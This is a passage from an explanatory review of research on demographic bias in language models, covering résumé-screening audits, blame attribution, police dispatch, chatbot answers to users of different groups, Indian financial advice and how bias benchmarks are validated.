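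Reasoning does not weaken all associations. Apsel and Jones repeated their test with words such as "cause" and "restore", which are neutral but usually appear near bad or good things. Reasoning did not reduce those associations in any model. It also made no difference on the skin-tone test, where the labels were "light" and "dark", perhaps because these words have good and bad connotations unrelated to people. Apsel and Jones think that reasoning may let a model apply the values from its post-training, which cover race and sex but not words such as "restore".

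A lower bias score on a word list may not carry over to other tasks. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 descriptions of patients. Both reasoning models overrepresented Black patients in diseases stereotypically associated with Black people, and were no better than GPT-4 had been.

### Tests made for human minds

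Even in people, the IAT may measure more than implicit associations. *Challenging the Mechanism for the Implicit Association Test* analyses data from 115,601 people on 39 topics with a statistical model that separates how easily someone reaches an answer from how sure they want to be before giving it. Caution explained more of the variation in scores than ease did. People are especially careful with pairings that conflict with a stereotype, which makes them look more biased than they are, according to Chicago Booth's *Are You Biased, or Just Cautious?*. The researchers do not think this invalidates the test, but two people can get the same score for different reasons.

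Token counts have the same ambiguity. A model may write more because a pairing is unusual, because it is checking an odd instruction or because it has noticed a sensitive topic. There is some evidence that length tracks difficulty. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), six models used more tokens on the content moderation choices that took people longer. But Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that treating reasoning text as human-like thought leads to questionable research. Length is also a doubtful measure of effort if much of the text is unnecessary, and Quanta Magazine describes an experiment in which removing half of the reasoning text barely affected a model's performance.

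The word "implicit" applies even less well to language models. Psychologists use it for associations that operate automatically and that people may not endorse. Embeddings learn from text that includes deliberately stated prejudice, and *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that WEAT therefore mixes explicit and implicit bias. Bai and colleagues' test involves no time pressure and doesn't measure reaction times. They warn against comparing its scores with human scores and use "implicit" only to mean that the measurement is indirect.

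A test of stereotyped associations can be useful if its scores predict what a model does. Bai and colleagues found that when GPT-4's word association score rose by 1, the odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group rose by a factor of 2.68. For a model that otherwise decided evenly, that would mean an unfavourable decision about 73 percent of the time. Scores from OpenAI's embeddings predicted the decisions less well. But GPT-4 completed the word list and made the decision in the same prompt, so the first answer could have influenced the second. The decisions also closely resembled the word lists, since both involved Julia, Ben and a choice between weddings and management. Word lists may predict much less about how a model handles a real employer's prompt, which contains a job description and a CV.

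## Do language models decide differently about people from different groups?

To test models on realistic decisions, researchers use correspondence experiments, which change only a cue to a person's group, such as an applicant's name. The design comes from experiments on human employers. In the best-known one, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly gave half the résumés a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, and half an African American-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones. Applicants with white-sounding names received one callback for about every 10 résumés, compared with one for about every 15 for the others. A white-sounding name increased callbacks by as much as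 eight extra years of experience.

Researchers can test a model for bias by submitting each résumé under two names and comparing the decisions. An employer might notice the duplicate, but a model that handles each request separately can't. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used this method with 24,024 pairs of profiles for entry-level jobs at large American companies. Each pair had one white name and one Black name, and the models had to answer "yes" or "no" to inviting the candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, said yes only to the white name in 953 pairs and only to the Black name in 443, so its yes rate was 2.1 percentage points higher for white names ((953 − 443)/24,024). In the other 94 percent of pairs, it gave both names the same answer.

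### Weak points of the method

An employer might take some names as a sign of a poor background and react to class rather than race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this using birth certificates, which record the mother's education, and found little relationship between the social background associated with a name and the callbacks it received.

Because the files are otherwise identical, the experiment detects only reactions to the name. In 2018 Amazon disclosed that a recruiting tool it had developed discriminated against graduates of women's colleges (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*). An auditor who swapped only the first names would have missed this discrimination.

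Models can also infer a person's group from details that nobody thinks to remove, but this may not affect their decisions. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 620 versions of 20 résumés, changing only a passage about activities and interests. Nine models identified the intended background, such as Vietnamese or First Nations Australian, about 76 percent of the time. But when the models scored the résumés from 0 to 100, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points.

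Other problems arise when a model compares two people side by side. When Chen and Xiao forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly picked whichever candidate came first. Minority candidates also appeared to be selected at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94 percent of pairs equal and the gap disappeared. As in the word-list tests, a forced choice can exaggerate a tiny preference. Chen and Xiao call the gap spurious, but an employer with one vacancy who forbade ties could still produce it. According to *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) likewise found that ties and order preferences were comparable to the demographic effects in an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage.

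### Hiring

Much of this research is about hiring, which is now also the subject of litigation. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells screening software to most of the largest American companies, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

The most realistic test material comes from a Texas school district. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used 801 real applications for teaching jobs there, each with a résumé and a transcript of a video interview. The researchers changed names, pronouns and other cues to make eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated the candidates from 1 to 5. Women received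 moderately higher ratings than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates generally received higher ratings than white ones, though the differences were smaller in Mistral's models. The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, or replaced the district's name with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia.

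An and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage for women but a different pattern for race. They generated about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned experience, education and skills, and had five models score them from 0 to 100. According to the researchers' summary in VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five models favoured women, and most scored Black men lower than white men. GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points above white men, white women 0.22 above, and Black men 0.30 below. Averaged over the sexes, Black candidates scored only about 0.07 points lower than white candidates, so an audit that compared candidates by race alone would have found almost no difference.

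Gao and colleagues ran their yes-or-no test on 14 models. GPT-3.5, the only one from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. Of the 13 later models, some had no significant racial gap and the rest favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points in a small Llama model. They also tested 12 of the later models for sex bias, and ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points in Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

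Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that produce embeddings of whole texts rather than verdicts. Software can use these embeddings to rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. The researchers put different names on 554 résumés and ranked them against 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They took the closest 10 percent of résumés for each job and checked whether any group was over-represented. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1 percent of the tests and Black names in 8.6 percent. Men's names had one in 51.9 percent and women's in 11.1 percent. Black men fared worst, with white men ahead of them in all 27 tests comparing the two groups.

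These figures show how often a group had a significant advantage, not how large the advantage was. Wilson and Caliskan blur this distinction in their 2025 summary, where they write that Black men's names were selected 0 percent of the time compared with white men's. The result for race also depends on the choice of names. In the main analysis, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations. When the researchers matched the names for frequency, Black names had the advantage in 51.9 percent of tests and white names in 22.2 percent. The models may have responded partly to how common a name was. The matching is rough, because several names (Hope, May, Virginia, Kenya) are also ordinary words or place names.

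In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) added names, pronouns, memberships and short personal descriptions to 2,484 anonymous résumés and had five models estimate a salary for each version. All five gave higher average estimates to the male versions, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent. Some of the gap came from the descriptions, which might call a man "technical" and a woman "understanding". When the researchers used the same descriptions for both sexes, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert.

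The most reassuring results come from *Minimal But Conditional*, a July 2026 audit of three current models. The researchers first confirmed that the models could tell strong candidates from weak ones. They then tried to provoke bias by weakening the candidates, loosening the instructions and adding language about "culture fit", but differences by race and sex stayed very small. The models preferred candidates who seemed more experienced, though most of that preference came from how the researchers had built the résumés. The one open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, also reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

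There is less evidence from other countries. *Can AI Judge You?* cites one study of India in which models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often, and another in which changing names associated with sex, caste or region had no significant effect.

### Why the hiring studies disagree

| Study | Task | Women and men | Black and white candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate real applications from 1 to 5 | Women ahead | Black candidates generally ahead |
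| An and colleagues | Score invented résumés from 0 to 100 | Women ahead | Black women ahead, Black men mostly behind |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Answer yes or no | Men ahead | White candidates ahead |
| Gao and colleagues, later models | Answer yes or no | Women ahead, or no gap | Black candidates ahead, or no gap |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Rank by similarity to a job description | Men usually ahead | White candidates usually ahead |
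| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Men ahead | Varies by model |

Gao and colleagues attribute the change in direction to newer generations of models. Their design partly supports this, because they gave every model the same profiles and prompt. But they tested only one model from 2023, and GPT-3.5 favoured women in both of the first two studies in the table. The studies may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but even that might not explain the disagreement. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé-screening studies of the same version of ChatGPT, one of which found extensive racial and gender biases while the other found neither.

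The task probably explains much of the rest. A model can answer a question about salary by predicting what someone like the applicant earns, and men earn more on average. A question about whether to hire someone is closer to a judgement of merit, where relying on a stereotype is harder to justify. Wilson and Caliskan instead used models to measure how closely two texts resemble each other, so anything about a name that affects the embedding, including how common it is, can move a résumé up or down the ranking.

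The size of the gap also depends on how much context the prompt gives. Keita and colleagues report that Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates after adding realistic hiring details to the prompt. A small gap in a test without such details is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave with an employer's own instructions.

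### How a small average gap affects who passes

Even a difference of 0.3 points out of 100 can change who passes if an employer uses a cut-off, as many would. Suppose white men's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, and 35 percent of them reach a cut-off of 80. Their average is then about 76.9, because 35 percent of a bell curve lies more than 0.385 standard deviations above the middle. If equally qualified Black men average 0.3 points less, the cut-off is 0.42 standard deviations above their average, and 33.6 percent of them reach it, which is 3,360 out of 10,000 instead of 3,500.

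That loss of 1.4 percentage points matches An and colleagues' estimate for Black men, relative to white men, with GPT-3.5 at a cut-off of 80, which about 35 percent of applicants reached. They estimate that Black women gain 1.7 points and white women 1.4. If 35 percent of white men pass, then 33.6 percent of Black men and 36.7 percent of Black women do. The ratio of those two rates is 0.92, well above the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires, so the system passes even though it rejects some people because of their names.

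A stricter cut-off affects fewer people but a larger share of those who would have passed. If only 5 percent of white men get through, the same 0.3 points reduces the rate for Black men to 4.6 percent. They lose nearly 8 percent of their places, compared with 4 percent at the lower cut-off.

Real scores are less regular than a bell curve. In GPT-3.5, white women's average advantage was little more than half that of Black women, yet the two groups' gains at the cut-off were nearly the same. In Gaebler and colleagues' applications, before they changed any names, the direction of the racial gap depended on the cut-off. Black and Hispanic applicants more often received a 5, while white applicants more often received at least a 4, though these estimates were imprecise. Employers therefore need to test the system at the cut-off they will use.

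### Promotions, loans and evictions

In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a Manhattan Institute report, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between two people in 24 situations. The person chosen received a benefit in half of the situations, such as a promotion, a mortgage or an organ transplant, and a harm in the other half, such as a layoff, an eviction or a deportation. The two people had different files, so Rozado gave each pair of files to the model twice, swapping the sexes the second time.

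The models chose the woman in 56.4 percent of the favourable decisions. A model that judged only the files would pick the same file both times, and so choose one woman and one man. The share of file pairs in which the models chose the woman both times was therefore about 13 percentage points higher than the share in which they chose the man both times. When Rozado deleted the line stating each person's sex but kept the names, the models chose the woman less often, in 54.1 percent of decisions. Only the two medical decisions showed no significant preference.

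In the unfavourable decisions, the models chose men 51.3 percent of the time, which is close to even. If they favoured women in general, they should have chosen men more often for layoffs and evictions. The difference was significant in only one unfavourable situation, a relationship dispute in which the models more often found the man at fault. Differences by ethnicity were extremely small in the favourable decisions and disappeared when the models saw names without a stated ethnicity.

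Listing order affected the models' choices slightly more than sex did. The models chose the first person listed in 57.2 percent of the favourable decisions. If the two effects add up, an auditor who always listed the woman first would find that the models chose women 64 percent of the time. An auditor who always listed the man first would find 49 percent and conclude that the models were nearly neutral. Rozado also cites an earlier study in which models preferred women when comparing two résumés but rated men and women almost equally when they saw one résumé at a time.

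### Police dispatch

Emergency calls show how much bias depends on whether the facts already determine the decision. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 15 calls, each written in two versions. The versions differed in whether the caller mentioned signs that someone was Muslim, whether a person was male or female, or whether the caller described a suspect as a Black man. Eleven models assigned each call one of five priority levels, from no police response to an immediate specialised response. Repeating the calls in English and Mandarin produced 19,800 answers.

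The cue changed the priority by an average of 0.015 levels in the six calls about violence in progress and 0.207 levels in the other nine, where the urgency was less clear. The direction of the change varied between calls. Signs that a man was Muslim raised the priority by 0.39 levels in English when he left a backpack in a subway station, but lowered it by 0.23 when he stood near a monument with a backpack. A few models caused most of that decrease, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which lowered the priority by 1.67 levels. Effects of sex were about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, while effects of race were about half as large in Mandarin.

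When a caller reported being followed home, describing the follower as a Black man lowered the call's priority by 0.22 levels in English. A lower priority could spare an innocent man an encounter with the police, or leave a caller in danger without help. The researchers compared this with a suspect whose race was not stated, so they cannot tell whether the effect came from the word "Black" or from mentioning any race. They wrote only five calls for each attribute, and their choice of calls could partly explain why the average effect was larger for religion than for race.

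### Blame in personal conflicts

In ordinary conversations, people ask chatbots who is in the wrong. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 accounts in which the narrator describes treating someone badly and asks for advice. Each account has two versions, one narrated by a man and one by a woman. Ten models answered the accounts, and another model rated their answers.

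In conflicts between partners, the models' answers placed full blame on men 23 percentage points more often than on women, on average. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 90.2 percent for men and 67.9 percent for women. Men also received more condemnation and less empathy. In conflicts at work or in public, the gap in full blame was about 6 points.

The gap in full blame by sex was largest for invasions of privacy, at 26 points, where physical strength has little to do with the harm, and smallest for minor violence, at 19. The gap is therefore unlikely to come only from the view that a man who hurts a woman usually poses more danger than a woman who hurts a man. That view could help explain the models' severity ratings, which differed most by sex for minor violence.

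Swapping the sexes in the partner conflicts changes both people at once, however, so a man who wrongs his girlfriend becomes a woman who wrongs her boyfriend. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects by rewriting 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They rewrote each post in all four combinations of the two people's sexes. Making the writer a woman reduced the odds that a model blamed her by 9 to 52 percent, depending on the model. Making the other person a woman multiplied the odds that the model blamed the writer by 2.7 to 9.2.

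In one post, the writer refused to move near a partner's university because the degree seemed unlikely to justify the cost. All four models excused a male writer whose partner was male, but three blamed him when the partner was female. Changing the partner from male to female also turns a gay couple into a straight one, but the couple's orientation does not explain the overall pattern. The effect was about as large for female writers, for whom the same change turns a straight couple into a lesbian one.

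Much of GAMA-Bench's gap between partners therefore probably comes from the victim's sex. This would also help explain why the gap is smaller in its public conflicts, which don't state the other person's sex. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, changing one person's sex altered only 5 to 19 percent of verdicts, depending on the model, and 64 to 73 percent of those changes favoured women.

### Are reversed gaps unfair?

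Many of these results are reversed gaps, meaning differences that favour a historically disadvantaged group. Gao and colleagues regard these gaps as a new kind of unfairness, because they think a screener that systematically favours either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment.

The best argument for this position starts with the individual applicant. A man who loses an interview because his name is Greg has been judged on something irrelevant to the job, just as applicants named Lakisha were in the 2004 résumé experiment. He may have grown up poorer than the person who gets the interview, and he did nothing to cause her group's disadvantage. Hundreds of companies can reject him for the same reason if they all use the same model, whereas a biased recruiter affects only one company. The legal concept of disparate treatment also covers him. In these experiments, nobody had decided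 to correct an injustice or measured how large the correction should be.

The opposing view is that a model that treats groups equally can preserve unequal treatment elsewhere. Two identical résumés may not represent equal achievement if one applicant overcame more to build hers. Wilson and Caliskan cite Drage and Mackereth (2022), who argue that solving inequities in AI screening requires accounting for structural imbalances of power. Wilson and Caliskan also note that common methods of removing bias are based on the ideal of sameness between groups.

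A model that favours Black applicants can offset discrimination by recruiters later in the hiring process. In a hypothetical example, a model passes 36 percent of applicants from each group to recruiters, who then interview 20 percent of the white candidates and 18 percent of the Black ones. The final interview rates are 7.2 and 6.5 percent. If the model still passed 36 percent of Black applicants but only 32.4 percent of white applicants, both groups would end at 6.5 percent, and removing the model's gap would make the final outcome less equal. In a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications, Kline and colleagues (2022) found that distinctively Black names lowered the employer response rate by 2.1 percentage points. Only one of the gaps in favour of Black names in Gao and colleagues' test was larger, the 3.0 points in the small Llama model.

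However, a model's preference can offset a disadvantage only where one exists, and many of these gaps don't meet that condition. Gaebler and colleagues found an advantage for women in applications for teaching jobs, where 67 percent of the applicants were already women. An and colleagues found that white women gained while Black men lost. Women's disadvantage in hiring is also no reason to blame a man more than a woman for reading a partner's messages. There is therefore a much stronger case for a deliberate correction, based on measured discrimination at a particular employer, than for whatever preference a model happens to have.

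Before correcting a gap in either direction, a developer would also need to know whether the model raises one group's scores or lowers the other's. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a test that includes résumés with no name for comparison. For a human resources job, one DeepSeek model rated résumés with women's names above the nameless version, but not those with men's names. A Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate's résumé lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name. Comparing only men with women could have hidden that penalty.

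## Do users from different groups get different answers from chatbots?

The hiring and blame experiments test for bias in how a model judges other people. But most chatbot users want something for themselves, such as help with their own résumé, and a chatbot could also give a user named Lakisha worse answers than a user named Emily. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, call fairness toward the user first-person fairness. Third-person fairness is fairness toward people whom a system ranks or screens. A request can involve both. If Lakisha asks for a reference letter for Emily, Lakisha's name might affect how well the chatbot writes, and Emily's might affect how it describes her.

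### How a chatbot learns who is asking

Some users state their age, sex or religion in the question. Others reveal a name without meaning to, for instance by pasting in a résumé. ChatGPT has a memory feature that carries facts from one chat into later ones, and the fact it stores most often is the user's name. Users can also write custom instructions, a profile that applies across chats. When Eloundou and colleagues wrote, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 percent of chats.

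Users can delete a stored name, but they can't easily change their dialect, spelling or habits such as starting a request with "maybe", all of which can signal their group. In the dialect experiments described earlier, models judged the writers of tweets, but the same cues are present whenever someone types a question.

### OpenAI's test on real chats

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first large fairness test based on real chats. They collected 1.1 million opening messages, all in English, from paying ChatGPT users and sorted most of them into 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. They then had models answer the messages again under different stored names. They used only opening messages because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

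One user in a public collection of chats asked for "5 simple projects for ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT gave a different mix of the two kinds of project when the user was named Ashley than when the user was named Anthony. When the researchers replaced "5" with "some", the difference disappeared. Replies also vary by chance, so a single pair of answers is weak evidence that the name caused a difference.

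GPT-4o graded the pairs. It received the message and two replies, one generated for a woman's name and one for a man's, with no indication of which was which. It had to choose whether giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, the reverse would be, or neither would. When the instructions did reveal which reply went with which name, GPT-4o labelled nearly any difference harmful, and often did so again when the researchers swapped the labels.

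Some pairs of replies fit a stereotype by chance, so the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes. Suppose a chatbot suggests teaching projects to Ashley with probability a and to Anthony with probability b, and otherwise suggests engineering. A random pair of replies, one to each user, fits the stereotype with probability a(1 − b) and reverses it with probability b(1 − a), so the net rate is a − b. If both users get teaching projects half the time, a quarter of the pairs fit the stereotype, but the net rate is zero.

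In a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 percent for all six models tested. Rates were highest on open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2 percent when writing stories, while the five newer models stayed below 1 percent on every task. Rates for racial stereotypes were generally lower, except in restaurant recommendations. Accuracy, clarity and other measures of quality did not differ significantly by sex or race.

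A net rate of 0.1 percent means that the user's name makes about one reply in 1,000 more stereotypical. If ChatGPT has the name in 15 percent of chats, this affects at most 1,500 replies in every ten million chats. No single user could notice this pattern. For GPT-4o mini, rates were about twice as high when the name came from memory as when it came from custom instructions. ChatGPT receives custom instructions with a note that they are irrelevant to 99 percent of requests, which may explain part of the difference.

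The results for gender are more reliable than those for race. GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes had a correlation of 0.86 with the average ratings of human judges. For racial stereotypes, the correlation was 0.75 when comparing Asian users with white users, 0.67 for Black users and 0.34 for Hispanic users. OpenAI used its own model to grade its own models, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the human judges on gender about equally well, with a correlation of 0.85.

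Swapping names also has limits. Models represent rare names less reliably than common ones, so *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) recommends checking that the names being compared are represented about equally well before attributing a difference to the groups they suggest. Tests that use only opening messages also miss what happens later in a conversation. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of AI companions, found that GPT-4.1 agreed with beliefs expressed by women 19 percentage points more often than with those expressed by men, though this result is exploratory because several subgroups were small. More basically, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge, changing a name leaves the user's topic and writing style the same.

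### Writing style

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested whether writing style changes chatbots' answers. They took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two styles. One used features that linguists have found more often in women's English, including hedges ("maybe", "I think"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" instead of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other was more direct. Four models then answered both versions.

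The replies to the direct versions were more formal and used more complex language. GPT-4's emails scored 63.1 on an index of formality when the request was direct and 60.2 when it used the features associated with women. For job applications, the scores were 67.7 and 66.0. The replies to the direct versions were also harder to read, by about a third to half of a US school grade. Van Koevering and Field also report that the women-associated versions got shorter replies, but the difference in word count was significant only for GPT-4's emails. In a repeat of the experiment that added a man's or woman's name for the sign-off, the names had no significant effect on any measure of complexity.

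The models may have copied the style of the request. Van Koevering and Field argue against this because the complexity of a request explained at most 34 percent of the variation in the complexity of replies, and the same comparison for formality showed an even weaker relationship. But a weak overall relationship can still account for a small gap. The two versions of the email requests differed by 15 points in formality. If each extra point in the request added 0.2 points to the reply, copying would produce a gap of 3 points, about the size of the one they found. A better test would compare requests that are equally formal but differ in the other features.

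The rewriting may also have exaggerated the effect. Human raters gave the women-associated requests an average of 3.35 out of 5 for realism, and the direct ones 4.33. One rewritten request asked for a visa letter "if it's not too much trouble", then asked whether "we" could see another version "if it's okay with you". Few people of either sex write to a chatbot this way. The experiment shows that models respond to this style, but it does not measure how much worse real women's results are, if at all. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

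A simpler email isn't necessarily a worse one. *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) quotes Van Koevering as saying that an AI judge, when asked which output was more authoritative and competent, picked the one from the male-style request "most of the time." The study's figures show a weaker preference. When GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of documents on competence, it called 67 of them ties, chose the document from the direct (male-style) request 25 times and chose the other document 11 times.

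### Financial advice in India

*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) contains 31,734 answers from GPT-4o about invented Indian people. The request for advice stayed the same while details such as sex, age, education, caste and district changed. GPT-4o also had to estimate each person's wealth, savings and monthly income before and after following the advice. The prompts did not say how much money anyone had. Mahajan does not print the prompts' exact wording, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o treated the person as the user or as someone the user was asking about.

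In the test that did not mention caste or district, GPT-4o's assumed starting amounts averaged 264,700 rupees for men and 165,400 for comparable women, making the men's average 60.1 percent higher. Its projected amounts after the advice averaged 386,900 rupees for men and 263,600 for women. The relative gap fell to 46.8 percent, but the gap in rupees grew from 99,300 to 123,300.

These averages are misleading about the typical case. The median man started with 27,000 rupees and the median woman with 25,000, a difference of only 8 percent. Most of the gap comes from older people, for whom GPT-4o sometimes assumed large fortunes:

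| Age | Men's average starting resources compared with women's |
|---|---|
| 18 | 5.2% lower |
| 25 | 3.6% lower |
| 30 | 5.7% lower |
| 70 | 54.2% higher |

The differences at the three younger ages were not statistically significant.

Age may also explain why the gap in starting resources fell to 2.5 percent when the prompt named a person's district. Everyone in that test was 25, an age at which there was no significant gap even without a district. The result is therefore weak evidence for Mahajan's inference that GPT-4o relies less on sex when told where someone lives.

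At 25, men and women started with about the same monthly income, but GPT-4o projected that men would earn 12.3 percent more after the advice. Some of the advice was also stereotyped. GPT-4o advised one man to enrol in a government vocational training scheme and a woman to consider training in "tailoring, beauty services, or handicrafts". An AI judge found bias in more than 90 percent of the pairs of answers, but that figure is hard to interpret without a comparison to pairs about the same person, since those vary too.

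Caste also had large effects. After the advice, GPT-4o projected 114,000 rupees less for members of Scheduled Castes, historically the most excluded groups in the caste system, than for people in the General category. It mentioned government schemes in 71 percent of answers about Scheduled Caste members and 34 percent of those about General-category people. People with no stated caste got estimates close to those for the General category, so GPT-4o's default estimates were those of a relatively privileged person.

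Other research on financial advice covers more models and uses more natural questions. SmarterArticles' *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (2026) reports that Foltyn and Olsson tested 33 models and found an average gap of 1.8 percentage points between how much men and women were advised to invest in shares. It also describes a study in which Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues had 1,000 American adults write their own questions, which avoids the artificial wording of the Johns Hopkins experiment. The researchers then simulated people following the models' advice over a lifetime and found that it would bring most people closer to what economists recommend.

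### Personalisation and bias

Treating every user identically would make chatbots less useful. If someone mentions that they use a wheelchair and asks where to eat, suggesting restaurants with step-free entrances clearly helps, because the user supplied the information and it is directly relevant to the request.

Giving someone a less accurate answer because of who they are is clearly bias, whereas simpler wording might help some users. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), cited by Eloundou and colleagues, put a short description of the user before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 answered less accurately when the description suggested limited English or less education.

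Restaurant recommendations are a disputed case. A chatbot might suggest more Chinese restaurants to a user with a Chinese-sounding name than to other users. The best argument for this is that people with such names may be more likely to want Chinese food, so the list would satisfy more of them. A bad suggestion does little harm, and the user can ask for something else. Online shops make similar guesses from what customers have bought before.

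The best argument against tailoring recommendations to a user's name is that a name is poor evidence of what food a person wants. A user with a Chinese name may have it by marriage or may dislike Chinese food, and never asked the chatbot to consider ancestry. Such recommendations can also reinforce a stereotype across millions of conversations. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) found that chatbots made racially stereotyped recommendations whether users stated their identity or only hinted at it. The chatbots' answers also obscured this influence. The researchers want chatbots to disclose when a user's identity has affected a recommendation, which would at least let the user object.

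Disclosure matters more when mistakes can do more harm. A woman in India with substantial savings could get advice meant for someone poorer and never learn why, because GPT-4o gives lower estimates of women's wealth. Those estimates may be statistically reasonable, since women in India have less money than men on average, but the chatbot could avoid the problem by asking how much money she has. For workplace writing, Van Koevering and Field suggest that models should adapt to a document's audience rather than to the style of the request. For example, a manager needs the same things from a resignation letter whether or not the employee used "maybe" when asking the chatbot to write it.

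### Why outsiders rarely test real traffic

OpenAI was able to run its test because it had the chats and could replay them with different names. It cannot publish the messages without violating users' privacy, so nobody outside the company can fully reproduce the results. Outsiders can use public collections of chats, as the Johns Hopkins researchers did, but these rarely show what a chatbot had stored about the user. OpenAI published the text that passes custom instructions to its models so that others could imitate that feature, but researchers who use the programming interface cannot exactly reproduce ChatGPT's memory.

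One workaround is to invent users. For *The Personalization Trap* (2025), researchers gave 15 models made-up memories about a user and measured how many answers to questions about emotions changed. Another workaround is to recruit real users. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), Wang, Ho and Koyejo paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 questions into their own accounts. The researchers also put these questions to the underlying models through the programming interface, without giving them any information about a user. When asked to suggest companies the user might like, the model behind ChatGPT named Tesla 93 percent of the time through the interface but 35 percent in people's accounts.

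An audit that uses only the programming interface can therefore miss much of what users see. Made-up user profiles are an imperfect substitute for real accounts, because they generally produced even more varied recommendations. Recruiting real users is slow and expensive. Of the 1,606 people who started the survey, half dropped out, some because they did not want to log in to a chatbot account. The participants were Black and white men and women in equal numbers, but the published analysis compares their accounts with the interface and does not compare the groups with each other. Wang, Ho and Koyejo want companies to give researchers anonymised or realistic synthetic user profiles and to explain how personalisation works.

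## Do the measurements agree, and do they measure bias?

Many studies report bias without defining it. Blodgett and colleagues reviewed all 146 papers they knew of on bias in systems that process written text. They found only a vague reason for the work, or none, in 16 percent of the papers and no apparent ethical concern in 32 percent, often because the researchers treated bias as a problem of accuracy. Even when researchers studied the same task, such as machine translation, they defined bias differently and so measured different things.

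The measurements often did not match the harm that motivated them. Thirty of the papers, or 21 percent, mentioned allocative harm, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. For example, researchers would measure stereotypes in word embeddings and suggest that these might distort a CV filter, without testing one. Hiring experiments have since filled part of this gap, but people still use scores from one kind of test to support claims that require another kind.

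Whether a bias benchmark measures bias is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 percent came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the rest, readers could not tell whether one model had outscored another by chance.

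### From a concept to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend a framework from political science that separates four levels of measurement. For gender bias in hiring, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What it is | Gender bias in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the term | Fewer interviews, lower salary offers, colder references, adverts that put women off |
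| Systematized concept | One explicit definition, tied to something observable | Equally qualified men and women have different chances of an interview |
| Measurement instruments | The materials, prompts and scoring rules | 1,000 CVs, each submitted under a man's and a woman's name, with a yes-or-no question about an interview |
| Measurements | The resulting numbers | The model says yes to men 2 percentage points more often |

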